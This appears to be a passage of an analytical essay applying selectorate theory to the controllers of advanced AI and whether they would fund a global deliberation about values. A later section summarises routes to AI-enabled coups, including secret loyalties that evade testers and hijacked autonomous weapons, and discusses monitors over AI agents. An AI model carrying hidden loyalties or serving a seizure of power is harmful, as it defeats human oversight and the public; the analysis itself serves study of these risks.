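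In the earlier worked example, a leader with ten supporters spends 25 of her 1,000 budget on public goods. If the same change made her supporters as unsure of her as of her rival, she would have to spend the whole 1,000. Public goods would get 91, each supporter's private reward would rise from 25 to 91, and her surplus would fall from 726 to nothing. Insecure supporters would therefore raise spending on public goods a little but leave a well-meaning leader no money for a deliberation they had not asked for.

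Zeilberger concludes from this, oddly, that supporters may tolerate purges because those who survive get paid more. Her paper is theoretical, and she admits that the prediction about public goods fits badly with rulers such as Stalin and Amin. Most real cases probably fall between her two models, since even a ruler who purges often is better known to supporters than a challenger who has never held office.

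### Newer measures and tests

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since replaced their theory's old index. *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) builds a measure of W from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. The paper compares this measure with eight common indicators of regime type, using 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally fitted the data better, both across all countries and among democracies and non-democracies separately. The result among non-democracies is useful because differences between democracy and dictatorship cannot explain it. The comparison shows that W predicts policy better than the rival indicators do, but it does not show that changing W would change policy.

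In *Behind the Throne*, independent researchers (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) measured coalitions by asking roughly 1,000 country experts directly about the supporters of some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. A supporting group counted if losing its support would substantially raise the chance of the regime's fall. The experts placed the size of the whole coalition in one of five categories, and a statistical model converted their answers into a continuous scale.

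Democracies had larger coalitions on average, with a median score of 1.6 against −0.6 for autocracies. But autocracies varied much more, and 6 per cent of them scored above the democratic median. A regime's institutions did not reliably predict the size of its coalition. Military regimes usually had narrow support, but Egypt under Nasser scored about 1.3, while some military regimes in nineteenth-century Bolivia scored below −2. Knutsen and colleagues concluded that researchers who infer coalition size from the type of autocracy, as *The Logic of Political Survival* did in part, introduce considerable error.

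Their scores also complicate the East Asian argument. China in the 2000s scored around 1.7, slightly above the typical democracy. On this measure China had a large coalition, so its spending on public goods fits the theory. Hanson and Gallagher found that spending puzzling because they counted only a small party elite. Knutsen and colleagues measured support for a regime, which is broader than the set of people who can remove a leader. Still, a theory is hard to refute when a country's coalition can be tiny or huge depending on who counts as a member.

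The same data give some support to Hanson and Gallagher's main point, that membership matters. Knutsen and colleagues describe a 2024 companion study in which regimes backed by the urban working class expanded welfare programmes more than other regimes did, even for other social groups.

Smaller tests have given mixed results, but two country studies fit the theory. Wong compared Hong Kong and Singapore before and after 1997, when Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule, using Singapore to estimate what would have happened without the handover. Wong found that public goods rose with the size of the winning coalition. In a 2022 thesis, Dumanli found that when Turkey moved from a parliamentary to a presidential system, the coalition shrank, public goods declined and private goods increased. However, a change of constitution alters much else besides the number of people a leader needs.

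On air pollution, *Winning coalition size, state capacity, and time horizons* reports little support for the theory in its plain form. Large coalitions were associated with cleaner air only where the state could carry out its policies and the regime was likely to last long enough to see the benefit. GSDRC, which summarises development research, describes other tests that gave the theory qualified support. As regimes with large coalitions became more established, they generally improved education and political freedoms but not public health, while exclusive regimes generally cut public goods.

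Some of the variation in public goods provision has little to do with coalition size. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Political Life Cycles* that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, leaders also provide fewer when their revenue depends little on citizens' labour.

In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Bausch tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, which can hold other factors constant. Groups competed for a prize, which the winning leader then divided. Leaders who needed only a small coalition rewarded particular people and kept their loyalty in later rounds, while leaders with large coalitions gained no lasting advantage. This is fairly direct evidence for the loyalty mechanism, though the players risked much less than a dictator's inner circle.

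### From countries to AI controllers

The evidence suggests that, on average, rulers who depend on more people provide more of most public goods, though the effect is smaller than the 2003 book claimed and hard to separate from the effects of other features of democracy. The evidence justifies much less confidence in predictions about any one ruler, since North and South Korea differed widely under coalitions that specialists judged to be similar in size.

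AI controllers might also depend on far fewer people than any existing data set can distinguish. The lowest category that Knutsen and colleagues offered their experts was about 1 per cent of the population or less. In a country of 50 million, that covers any number up to about half a million, so a ruler who needed ten supporters would be in the same category as one who needed ten thousand. In the worked example, most of the shift from private rewards to public goods happened between ten supporters and a thousand. These data could not show a similar shift in a real country.

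Cross-country tests can therefore compare a junta with a parliament, but they can't show whether it matters if an AI company's leaders answer to five people or fifty. The only evidence on that question is the model's logic and a few experiments like Bausch's. Large companies might provide better evidence than countries, because their boards are small and it is usually clear who can dismiss the chief executive.

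The goods in these tests also differ from a worldwide deliberation about values. Most, such as schools, clinics and trade, serve one country's population and often make it richer. Civil liberties are a closer match, since people must be free to speak and meet to debate ultimate values openly. But the East Asian governments withheld these liberties while they built schools, and Bueno de Mesquita himself, writing with George Downs in 2005, described much the same pattern in durable autocracies.

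## What kind of good a broad deliberation about values is

The selectorate model contains a single public good, which everyone enjoys equally. A broad deliberation about values would supply several things: findings about what is worth pursuing, seats for participants, a public record and forum, and perhaps a decision that binds the AI controllers. A leader could fund some of these without the others, so it matters which are public goods and which would reduce her control.

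A public good is non-excludable, meaning that its owner cannot keep people from using it, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not leave less for others.

### Findings, seats, a forum and a decision

The deliberation's findings come closest to a pure public good. If the participants concluded, say, that a good future must let very different communities live in their own ways, any number of people could learn this without using it up. Once the organisers published the conclusion, nobody could keep it from anyone. The controllers could keep it to themselves until then, so findings are a public good only if somebody releases them.

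A leader can't win much loyalty with findings, though, since public goods give her no advantage over a challenger. Roads and courts need money every year, but a published finding remains available without further funding, so her supporters would still have it if they replaced her and her successor ended the deliberation.

Most people would also get little from a finding unless someone with power acted on it. A nurse who learns what advanced AI ought to serve can't make it serve that, but the controllers can. A controller who was unsure what to aim for might pay for an answer out of her discretionary surplus, for her own use. She would want a broad process only if she thought a wide range of people would reach better answers than a few experts.

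The model also assumes that everyone likes the public good. A finding that hedonistic utilitarianism is correct would affect everyone, but many religious people would regard it as a disaster. Pacifists object to national defence too, but conclusions about ultimate values would probably divide people much more.

Seats are both excludable and rival. If MacAskill's ten billion people took turns addressing the whole gathering for ten thousand years without breaks, each would have about 32 seconds. Small groups would let everyone talk for longer, but they wouldn't give anyone a bigger share of the world's attention. A realistic process would have far fewer seats, and these would probably bring pay, travel and prestige. A leader could give them to her supporters and their relatives, in which case they would be private goods.

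If a lottery chose an assembly of a thousand people from eight billion, each person would have a one in eight million chance of a seat. This would make the assembly representative, but the leader couldn't promise anyone a seat as a reward.

Anyone can read a public record without leaving less for others. The forum around it, where people argue, meet and publish replies, is partly excludable. Controllers can arrest a critic or close an account, but if they did this to many people, the deliberation would no longer be broad.

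A binding decision is barely a good, because it would transfer control over what the most capable AI systems ultimately serve from the current controllers to an assembly. In the model's terms, the assembly would take over the budget that the leader now divides.

Her supporters would object too. In the earlier example, a leader with ten supporters gives each of them a benefit of 5.49 a round, while everyone else gets 0.50. If an assembly took over the whole budget of 1,000 and spent it on public goods, everyone would get 3.16, about six times what outsiders had before but two-fifths less than the ten supporters had. The supporters would do better to desert to a challenger who promised to cancel the assembly. The controllers could give away less by letting the assembly decide only one limited matter, such as whether to delay settling other stars by fifty years.

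### Coordination goods

The forum is a public good that people can also use to organise against the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) call such goods coordination goods in *Development and Democracy*. *Foreign Affairs* published the essay, which also appeared as the Hoover Institution's *Richer but Not Freer*.

Opponents who want to win power have to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and agree on a strategy. Most public goods help them a little, since even a road can carry protesters to the capital. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs think that four matter most:

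- political rights, such as free speech and peaceful assembly
- wider human rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest and freedom to travel
- a free press
- access to higher education, which trains possible opposition leaders

Opponents badly need these goods, but the economy can mostly grow without them. A ruler can therefore withhold them and still tax a growing economy. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs think rulers learned this by trial and error. Until the 1980s, many repressive governments in Asia and Africa suppressed all kinds of public goods and damaged their economies. China, Russia and Vietnam were later more selective. China, for example, made Microsoft block words such as "freedom" and "democracy" in its blogging software while the economy grew quickly.

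To test the idea, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined the supply of public goods in about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Press freedom and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 per cent. Other public goods, such as primary schools, public transport and health care, either made no difference to survival or improved it. Autocrats behaved accordingly, suppressing coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. Fidel Castro greatly improved health care in Cuba, and North Korea committed itself to a literacy rate above 95 per cent, but both regimes were careful to restrict coordination goods.

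A reduction of this size compounds quickly. A government that would otherwise have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years. If the reduction is proportional, its yearly chance falls to between 72 and 77 per cent, and its five-year chance to between 19 and 26 per cent.

The causes are harder to establish than the pattern. A ruler already in trouble may concede press freedom, so the freedom could be partly a symptom of weakness, and its true effect would then be smaller than the reported one. Still, autocrats would be unlikely to withhold these goods so consistently if they thought them harmless.

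Cost doesn't explain why governments suppress coordination goods. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, these goods generally cost no more than other public goods and far less than defence or transport. Some cost more to suppress than to allow, because the government has to jam broadcasts, produce its own propaganda and break up opposition movements.

This weakens the worked example's hopeful point that even a tiny share of an enormous budget might cover a deliberation. If the deliberation is a coordination good, providing it also makes the leader less secure in office. The example allows a rough estimate of that loss, assuming she would otherwise be certain to stay in power and values only the money she keeps. With ten supporters, she keeps 726 a round, and with a discount factor of one half, all later rounds together are worth another 726 to her. A 15 per cent lower chance of reaching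 them costs her 109, more than four times the 25 she spends on public goods.

A leader with a thousand supporters keeps only 160 a round, so the same risk costs her 24, and she already spends 764 on public goods. The leader with ten supporters loses more because her office is more profitable. Her loss also grows if she is more patient. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same risk would cost her about 1,330, more than her whole budget for a round.

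### Whether a debate about values would help opponents

These sums matter only if a broad deliberation is a coordination good. It would need coordination goods to work, because people can't argue openly about what AI should serve unless they can speak, publish, travel and meet without fear of arrest. It would also give an opposition much of what it needs, by putting strangers with similar views in touch, giving good speakers a following, and producing a programme. It would add little to economic growth, so the controllers would lose little revenue by cancelling it.

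A published verdict would be particularly useful to opponents. Someone thinking of joining a protest wants to know how many others will come, because the police can crush a small protest, but a large one may bring down the government. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018), a paper on the release of economic data by dictatorships, explains that when everyone sees a piece of news and knows that everyone else has seen it, each person learns something about what the others believe. Suppose nine in ten members of a worldwide assembly concluded that no small group should decide what AI is for. Many people may have privately thought so for years, but now each of them would know that the others did too.

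There are also reasons to doubt the classification. Most philosophical arguments don't lead to protests. A debate on whether pleasure is the only thing good in itself looks much less dangerous than a free press, and the 2005 study has no category for it. Rulers also distinguish between kinds of speech.

The best evidence on this comes from Chinese censorship. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded millions of social media posts from nearly 1,400 services before the censors could reach them, then checked which posts disappeared. The censors left much criticism alone and concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together.

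Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, accept only a more cautious version of this conclusion. Many of the posts came from periods when the state was asking the public to criticise its policy proposals. The sample therefore mixed invited and uninvited criticism, and tolerance of invited criticism is weak evidence of tolerance for the uninvited kind. They re-examined the original data and studied the directives that censors received.

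The topic of criticism matters, as well as whether it was invited. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals in China. It distinguished criticism of the government's performance, such as its failure to provide public goods, from political challenges, which question the Communist Party's right to lead. The censors tended to tolerate criticism of performance and block political challenges. They were far more likely to block criticism that combined the two than criticism of performance alone.

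An open worldwide deliberation about values belongs with the coordination goods, even if the controllers convene it. It might seem harmless as long as the participants discussed happiness, fairness or the settlement of space, but a serious discussion of what AI should serve leads very quickly to the question of who should give it instructions, and that is a political challenge in Shao's sense. The case for classing a deliberation as a coordination good is much weaker when its organisers choose the questions and keep the participants apart.

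### What rulers gain from consultation

China also has examples of the restricted kind. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) describes local governments that ask citizens to reason about policy while the Party keeps the power to decide. The city of Wenling held a deliberative poll on local budgets in 2005, with participants chosen almost at random, and later made the practice permanent. Haining set up a pool of a hundred jurors, including forty ordinary citizens, to hear people's petitions against the authorities. A legal database contains 193 official documents on public hearings from 2001, 1,833 from 2010 and 1,476 from 2016.

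Some of these discussions are substantive. In 2005, officials at a Beijing workshop dismissed a proposal for public forums on petitions as too idealistic, because they considered the subject a matter of national security. Within about ten years, several local governments were using citizens' juries to discuss petitions, and forums elsewhere were arguing over land seizures and compensation. But the central government was tightening its control of dissidents and universities during the same period.

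He and Warren explain the combination by its benefits to rulers. Consultation gives rulers information they need to govern a complicated society and wins some approval from the people their decisions affect. It may also give the discontented somewhere to take their complaints. In one county in Jilin province, citizens' juries seem to have reduced the number of petitioners, although some scholars think public deliberation can increase it.

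The Party protects these benefits by limiting what people discuss and where. Political elites choose the issue, the scope and the level of government. Most deliberations are local and tend to cover municipal business and economic performance. A worldwide deliberation about ultimate values would exceed all of these limits, so the Chinese record is much better evidence for small consultations on subjects the controllers have picked than for one like this.

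Some autocrats take a larger risk and give the public information that could help it rebel. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* argues that this can protect them from rivals inside the regime. In its model, the leader first chooses how much to disclose. Disclosure raises the chance that a popular uprising overthrows the whole regime, including the rivals. The rivals then decide whether to try to remove him. If they succeed and the regime survives, they get the leader's larger share of its income. But fighting within the regime shows weakness and makes an uprising more likely, and the danger is greatest where the public is already well informed.

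A made-up example shows how disclosure can deter the rivals from a coup. Suppose the leader takes 70 per cent of the regime's income, the rivals take 30 per cent, and a coup would double the chance of an uprising. If the leader discloses enough to make that chance 36.4 per cent without a coup, the rivals have about a 64 per cent chance of keeping their 30 per cent. A coup would give them about a 27 per cent chance of getting 70 per cent. Their expected share is about 19 per cent either way, so they have nothing to gain from a coup. If a coup made an uprising five times as likely, a 12.5 per cent chance of an uprising without a coup would be enough to deter them. A leader whose removal would probably destroy the regime therefore needs to disclose less.

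The paper tests the argument on autocracies between 1980 and 2010. It measures openness by whether governments supplied 240 kinds of economic data that the World Bank collects. Leaders who were one standard deviation more open faced a coup risk about 35 to 40 per cent lower. In a new leader's first year, the risk was roughly 3.25 per cent in the more secretive autocracies and 1.75 per cent in the more open ones.

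These estimates rest on fewer than forty coups. Depending on the controls, the true reduction could be close to zero or as large as 58 per cent. The paper acknowledges that the data also can't show that disclosure prevented coups. Capable governments may be better at both collecting statistics and controlling rivals. Openness also has a drawback for rulers. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the same increase in disclosure went with a 38 to 61 per cent higher risk of democratisation.

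*Why do Autocrats Disclose?* also finds that leaders disclose more in their first five years in office, which fits the selectorate theorists' view that a new leader's coalition is nervous at first. It finds that personalist dictators, whose regimes depend on them personally, disclose less than other dictators.

By the same reasoning, AI controllers who had just taken charge and distrusted one another might open a public debate about values, so that none of them would dare to start a fight. Their motive would be strongest soon after the transition to advanced AI, when advocates of the long reflection want it to begin. But the motive would fade as the controllers became secure, perhaps within a few years, and nobody expects the long reflection to finish that quickly. The tactic also works only if an angry public could bring the controllers down. If it couldn't, a debate would be less dangerous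 to the controllers, but it also wouldn't deter them from fighting one another.

Rulers may also tolerate a freer press because it helps them monitor their own officials. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* attributes this argument to Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) and to Lorentzen (2014). A local official who steals public money will try to hide it from the capital, but journalists can expose him. The ruler has to weigh this benefit against the risk that the same journalists will stir up opposition. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin tested their theory on panel data, which follow the same countries over time, and found that dictators with abundant natural resources restricted the media more. A ruler with oil money depends less on a well-run economy and therefore has less need for honest officials.

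A debate about values would be a poor way to monitor officials, because an AI controller wouldn't learn from it whether her engineers were loyal or whether data-centre managers were stealing from her. She could learn which of her plans people would resist, which is closer to what Chinese officials learn from their consultations. She might get that information more cheaply from an opinion poll.

### Four possible designs

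The controllers could choose among very different processes, all of which somebody might describe as consulting humanity. The table compares four of them.

| Design | Findings | Seats | Public forum | Who decides | Risk to a leader with few supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret expert panel | The controllers can keep them | The controllers hand them out | None | The controllers | Very low |
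| AI simulation of citizens | The controllers can keep them | None | None, unless they publish the results | The controllers | Low |
| Published advisory citizens' assembly | Public | A few, by lottery | Yes | The controllers, in full view | Moderate; depends on the topic |
| Binding global assembly | Public | More, by lottery or election | Yes, worldwide | The assembly | Very high |

A leader who depended on ten people could safely fund the secret panel. It would cost almost nothing, she could fill it with people she trusted, and nobody outside would learn of a conclusion she disliked. If she wanted advice, the panel might even improve her decisions. But like the seminar of favourite philosophers, it would exclude most of humanity.

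An AI simulation would add points of view to a deliberation without including the people who hold them. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes how language models, AI systems that produce text, can serve as "proxy citizens". A developer gives the model survey answers, demographic details or a person's earlier statements. The model then generates the answers that person might give to new questions, predicts votes on new proposals, or stands in for people missing from a deliberation.

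The evidence so far suggests that simulations are poor substitutes for real deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares them with South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. A deliberative poll surveys people, lets them study and discuss the issue, and then surveys them again. The researchers built AI agents from real respondents' first answers and put the agents through the same steps. The agents failed to match the first survey, before any discussion had begun. They also gave too little weight to arguments attributed to fellow citizens. This second failure is more serious for a debate about values, because participants are there to learn from one another, and agents that discount each other's arguments can't show where a real discussion would have led.

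Later simulations may be more accurate, but even an accurate one would suit a nervous leader, because people would not meet, no speaker would win a following, and she could delete a result she disliked. Publishing the result would remove part of this protection. If people trusted the simulation, they would learn from its verdict what others were likely to conclude, much as they would from a real assembly's. Many probably would not trust it, because the people running it would also control the AI.

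The published advisory assembly is the least ambitious of the four that would count as a broad deliberation, provided that it drew on enough different people. Its members would have no power to give orders, so the controllers and their supporters could keep everything they had. But if the assembly recommended one course and the controllers publicly took another, their opponents would have a grievance that everybody knew about. A leader could reduce this risk by choosing a narrow question, holding separate meetings in each region, or forbidding any discussion of who should control AI. Each restriction would make the process safer for her but less useful as a long reflection. For example, participants would struggle to work out what AI should serve if they could not ask whether a handful of people should decide that.

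With such restrictions, a leader with few supporters could probably hold an advisory assembly safely, and the Chinese examples show that some authoritarian governments hold small ones. Without the restrictions, she would be funding a coordination good. She might still do so if she cared enough about the answer, or if she were so secure that the public could not harm her. Her ten supporters would have little reason to ask for it unless they valued the debate more than the money.

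She could not safely fund the binding assembly, because it would end her control if it worked as intended. It would also be hard for her to make a credible promise to obey it, because she could overrule any decision she disliked as long as the AI systems still followed her instructions. To make the promise credible, she would have to give up that power before she knew what the assembly would decide.

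An advisory assembly might come to bind the controllers without anyone intending it. Baogang He and Mark Warren consider two possible futures for deliberation in China. It may make authoritarian rule more stable, which in 2017 they thought more likely, or the government may come to rely on deliberation so heavily for its legitimacy that it has to keep conceding real powers to citizens. A controller who foresaw the second outcome would prefer to hold an assembly once and then dissolve it. People who wanted the assembly to matter would ask for regular meetings, to make its results harder to ignore each time.

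## How many supporters the controllers of advanced AI would need

Advanced AI could strengthen its controller's hold on power in three ways. It could do the work of people she now relies on, so she needs fewer supporters. It could help her win supporters for less money, for instance by persuading people who would otherwise want payment. It could also help her catch supporters who plan to desert. Writers on AI and power often fail to distinguish these effects, although only the first changes W, the size of the winning coalition.

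### Fewer, cheaper or better-watched supporters

In the earlier worked example, a leader has a budget of 1,000 and needs a thousand supporters out of a selectorate of a million. Changing one thing at a time shows how the effects differ.

In the selectorate model, persuasion works through affinity, a supporter's personal attachment to the leader. Suppose AI-written messages create an attachment worth 1 a round to each supporter, about a third of the 3.04 that each gets from her spending. A defector gives up that attachment for good, which costs 2 in total when the discount factor is one half. The survival condition becomes:

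2 × v(m, W) + 2 = v(R, W) + s × v(m, W)

For surveillance, suppose the leader catches half of all plotters before they act. A plotter she catches loses the private reward forever but suffers nothing worse. A supporter who thinks of deserting then faces an even chance of the challenger's offer and an even chance of living as an outsider:

2 × v(m, W) = ½ × [v(R, W) + s × v(m, W)] + ½ × [2 × s × v(m, W)]

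| What AI changes | Public goods | Private rewards | Leader's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (1,000 supporters) | 764 | 76 | 160 |
| She needs only 10 supporters | 25 | 249 | 726 |
| Persuasion attaches supporters to her | 120 | 12 | 868 |
| She catches half of all plotters | 561 | 56 | 383 |

When the leader needs only ten supporters, public goods fall from 91 per cent of her spending to 9 per cent. Persuasion and surveillance leave public goods at 91 per cent of her spending but reduce the total she spends, so she keeps more for herself. Unlike the 91 per cent share, the amounts she spends and keeps depend on invented values for the strength of attachment and detection.

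The effects also need different safeguards. A law that required human soldiers would keep up the number of people a ruler needs, but it wouldn't stop her from easily persuading those soldiers or reading all their messages.

### People who can refuse orders

Large undertakings have always needed many workers. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. She argues that a small group with an AI workforce could do as much without convincing as many people that its plans are acceptable.

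A leader may need people's labour without needing their approval. Most Manhattan Project workers, for example, didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. The winning coalition is therefore usually far smaller than the leader's workforce. Automation shrinks the coalition further by replacing people who could bring the leader down by refusing orders, and the commanders who matter because those people obey them. A general is a valuable supporter because soldiers follow his orders. If the leader's office controls drones directly, she may need neither the general nor the soldiers.

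Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the argument about soldiers at length. Anyone staging a coup today has to convince soldiers to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Fully autonomous weapons could let one person seize power without human help.

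Seizing power with few human supporters wouldn't require a fully automated army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A large human army is therefore weak protection against a coup if a small part of the armed forces is autonomous and answers to one person.

The report describes four ways to get control of such a force:

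- The armed forces could deploy systems that put one leader's orders above the law.
- A developer could build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find.
- Someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over systems already in service.
- A group could secretly build an army of its own.

A flawed chain of command would mostly help a head of state or a senior officer. Secret loyalties would mostly help the people who run an AI project, and hacking would help whoever had the strongest AI. So automation could reduce the number of supporters a president needs, but the company that supplies her weapons could become a rival.

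A ruler who seized power with human allies could later replace them with AI, and those allies may expect this. In Zeilberger's version of the selectorate model, a ruler must pay more to keep supporters who feel insecure, so automation could raise the cost of staying in power before it makes her safe.

Officials can also refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments depend on people who interpret the law and use their own judgement in applying it. Police officers and soldiers can disobey, overthrow the government, or let others overthrow it. AI officials that worked as intended would not build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

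Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because AI is cheaper and more consistent, and because rival states are doing it. A government could therefore end up needing fewer supporters without anyone planning a coup or choosing that result.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, also worry about officials losing discretion, but they consider the opposite danger too. If powerful AI spreads quickly to private groups, the state may lose authority to them. The size of the government's coalition would then matter less, because the government would no longer be in control.

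Taxpayers have a different kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes, labour and military service. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to an oil-rich state, which can ignore its citizens and buy the loyalty of its elites and army. In a fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours uses to illustrate the danger, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue by 2032.

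Most taxpayers in an autocracy were never in the winning coalition, so losing their taxes doesn't shrink it. The loss does weaken Olson's landlord motive, because the ruler no longer gains much when citizens are productive, and it makes strikes less damaging. In a democracy, the electoral rules that set the coalition's size still apply when machines take people's jobs. To need fewer supporters, a leader would have to break those rules or make elections matter less. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections might be too infrequent to influence very fast events, and that lobbying and misinformation could also distort them.

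### How far AI companies can replace their own staff

The people who build advanced AI can refuse to build it, leave for a rival, or tell the public what their employer is doing. Many of them now need access to the most capable models to do their jobs. Forethought expects that once AI systems can do AI research, a company could restrict that access to a few senior executives.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic released that June. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January 2026 that the share was 70 to 90 per cent, so it may not have changed much between January and May.

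Newer figures cover research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervised. This is level four on a scale by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from zero (no AI involvement) to five (no human involvement). More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above level three, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached level five.

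All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product it is measuring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

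The figures also measure tasks rather than who could stop the company. Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals. In one experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, whereas two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

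If Claude does most of the work and a few dozen people choose its goals, the company needs fewer employees, but each of those few dozen may be harder to replace. The evidence suggests that the number of technical staff whose support matters is falling, perhaps quickly, but it doesn't show that the number is close to zero. A better test would be whether a company could train its next leading model after most of its researchers resigned.

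### Persuasion and surveillance

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs the support of at least half the public to carry out a policy. The elite can pay to change people's opinions, and changing twice as many people's opinions costs more than twice as much. AI lowers the cost of persuasion in the model, so it could make supporters less expensive to win, but the elite would still need as many of them.

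A made-up example shows how much the cost of persuasion could matter. Suppose an elite needs half the public to agree with its policy, which is worth 1 to the elite, and changing the minds of a share x of the public costs 25x². If 35 per cent already agree, winning over another 15 per cent costs 0.56, which is less than the policy is worth, so the elite goes ahead. If only 25 per cent agree, the cost rises to 1.56 and the elite gives up. If AI cuts the cost to 4x², winning over half the public costs exactly 1, so the elite can get the policy without spending more than it is worth, even if nobody agrees at first.

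Kunievsky finds that a single elite tends to push the public towards an even split. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next, and when opinion is evenly divided it has to change few minds whichever one it chooses. A rival elite can produce the opposite result, because an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to win over. Each side may then prefer to push opinion so far in its own direction that it is hard for the other to reverse.

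The model assumes that persuasion works, without testing this. But it shows why counting supporters could mislead. A leader who could manufacture the approval of fifty million voters at almost no cost would have little more reason to please them than if she didn't need them at all. Competition offers some protection, provided that her rivals have equally good persuasion tools.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let governments watch far more people, more accurately, and perhaps to predict and stop unrest before it creates any pressure. Such surveillance could also expose a plot inside the coalition while the challenger was still looking for allies.

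Rulers could watch AI workers much more closely than human ones, since no secret police has ever been able to check everything officials do before they do it. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic does this for safety, which is sensible, but a ruler with an AI civil service could use the same method to find and correct any system that refused an illegal order.

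### Who else could stop the controllers

AI controllers would still depend on people outside their own organisation for chips, electricity, and data centre sites. Anthropic says that chip production and power supply, rather than the quality of its models, may limit AI progress.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a model of bargaining between humanity and AI to study how long such dependence protects people. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second side is the people who control it. Their independence, θ, is the share of AI's full productivity that remains without other people's cooperation. It ranges from 0, where they can produce nothing alone, to 1, where they need nobody else.

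Suppose people other than the controllers of advanced AI need a tenth of the world's resources to keep working and to be as well off as they were before AI. If the controllers would lose 30 per cent of their output without these people, both sides can gain from a deal that gives the others their tenth. If the controllers would lose only 5 per cent, they do better alone, unless they care about the others. But if the others could also destroy 10 per cent of total output, the controllers would again prefer to hand over the tenth, though only to avoid the damage.

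A supplier that the controllers need has leverage only if nobody can replace it or if it acts together with the other suppliers. If the controllers can buy the same input from several groups that compete, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would with no deal. In a computed example, Mohseni gives a small elite control of computing and its supply chain. Even if AI has no concern for this elite, the elite stays better off than it was before AI until AI hardly needs anyone. The rest of the population has to rely on AI's goodwill much earlier.

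These results depend on chosen parameter values and on the assumption that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and they don't include dates. But they help to sort the possible members of a larger coalition by how easily a controller could replace them. A controller who can buy electricity from many companies doesn't need the support of any particular one. The Dutch company ASML is in a stronger position because it is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

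Even ASML may not belong to the winning coalition, though, because installed chips keep working after deliveries stop. A supplier can slow the controllers down, but it can remove them only if a rival gets the chips and overtakes them, or if the controllers' hardware wears out before they find a substitute.

Suppliers may also act before they lose their leverage. In Mohseni's model, people who expect worse terms once AI is stronger may halt its development, even when a different bargain would have left both sides better off. They do this because the side gaining power can't credibly promise what it will do later. A challenger in the selectorate model has the same problem when he promises to reward defectors.

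Host governments have more direct power, since they can send police into a company's data centres or cut off the electricity. 80,000 Hours cites this kind of response as one reason power might stay distributed, because voters, the media and civil society would lose from its concentration and would try to resist. It adds that AI might turn out less powerful than expected, and that would-be rulers might be afraid to rely on systems that could turn on them. But governments could become dependent too. In 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario, the leading AI company also supplies the government's AI advisers, and a proposal to block the company's merger is quietly dropped after those systems warn of economic collapse.

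Allied states could have a similar veto over AI infrastructure on their territory. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more governments have the power to run AI systems. An ally that hosts half of the computing power could decide who leads in AI by withdrawing it, whereas one that hosts a tenth could only cause inconvenience.

Rival developers matter as challengers rather than supporters, because an engineer, investor or government unhappy with one developer can turn to another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the leading companies very close together in March 2026. On a leaderboard where people vote on competing answers, Anthropic led OpenAI, which was fourth, by 22 points. With that gap, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. The best open-weight model, which anyone can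 download and run, was 3.3 per cent behind the best closed one.

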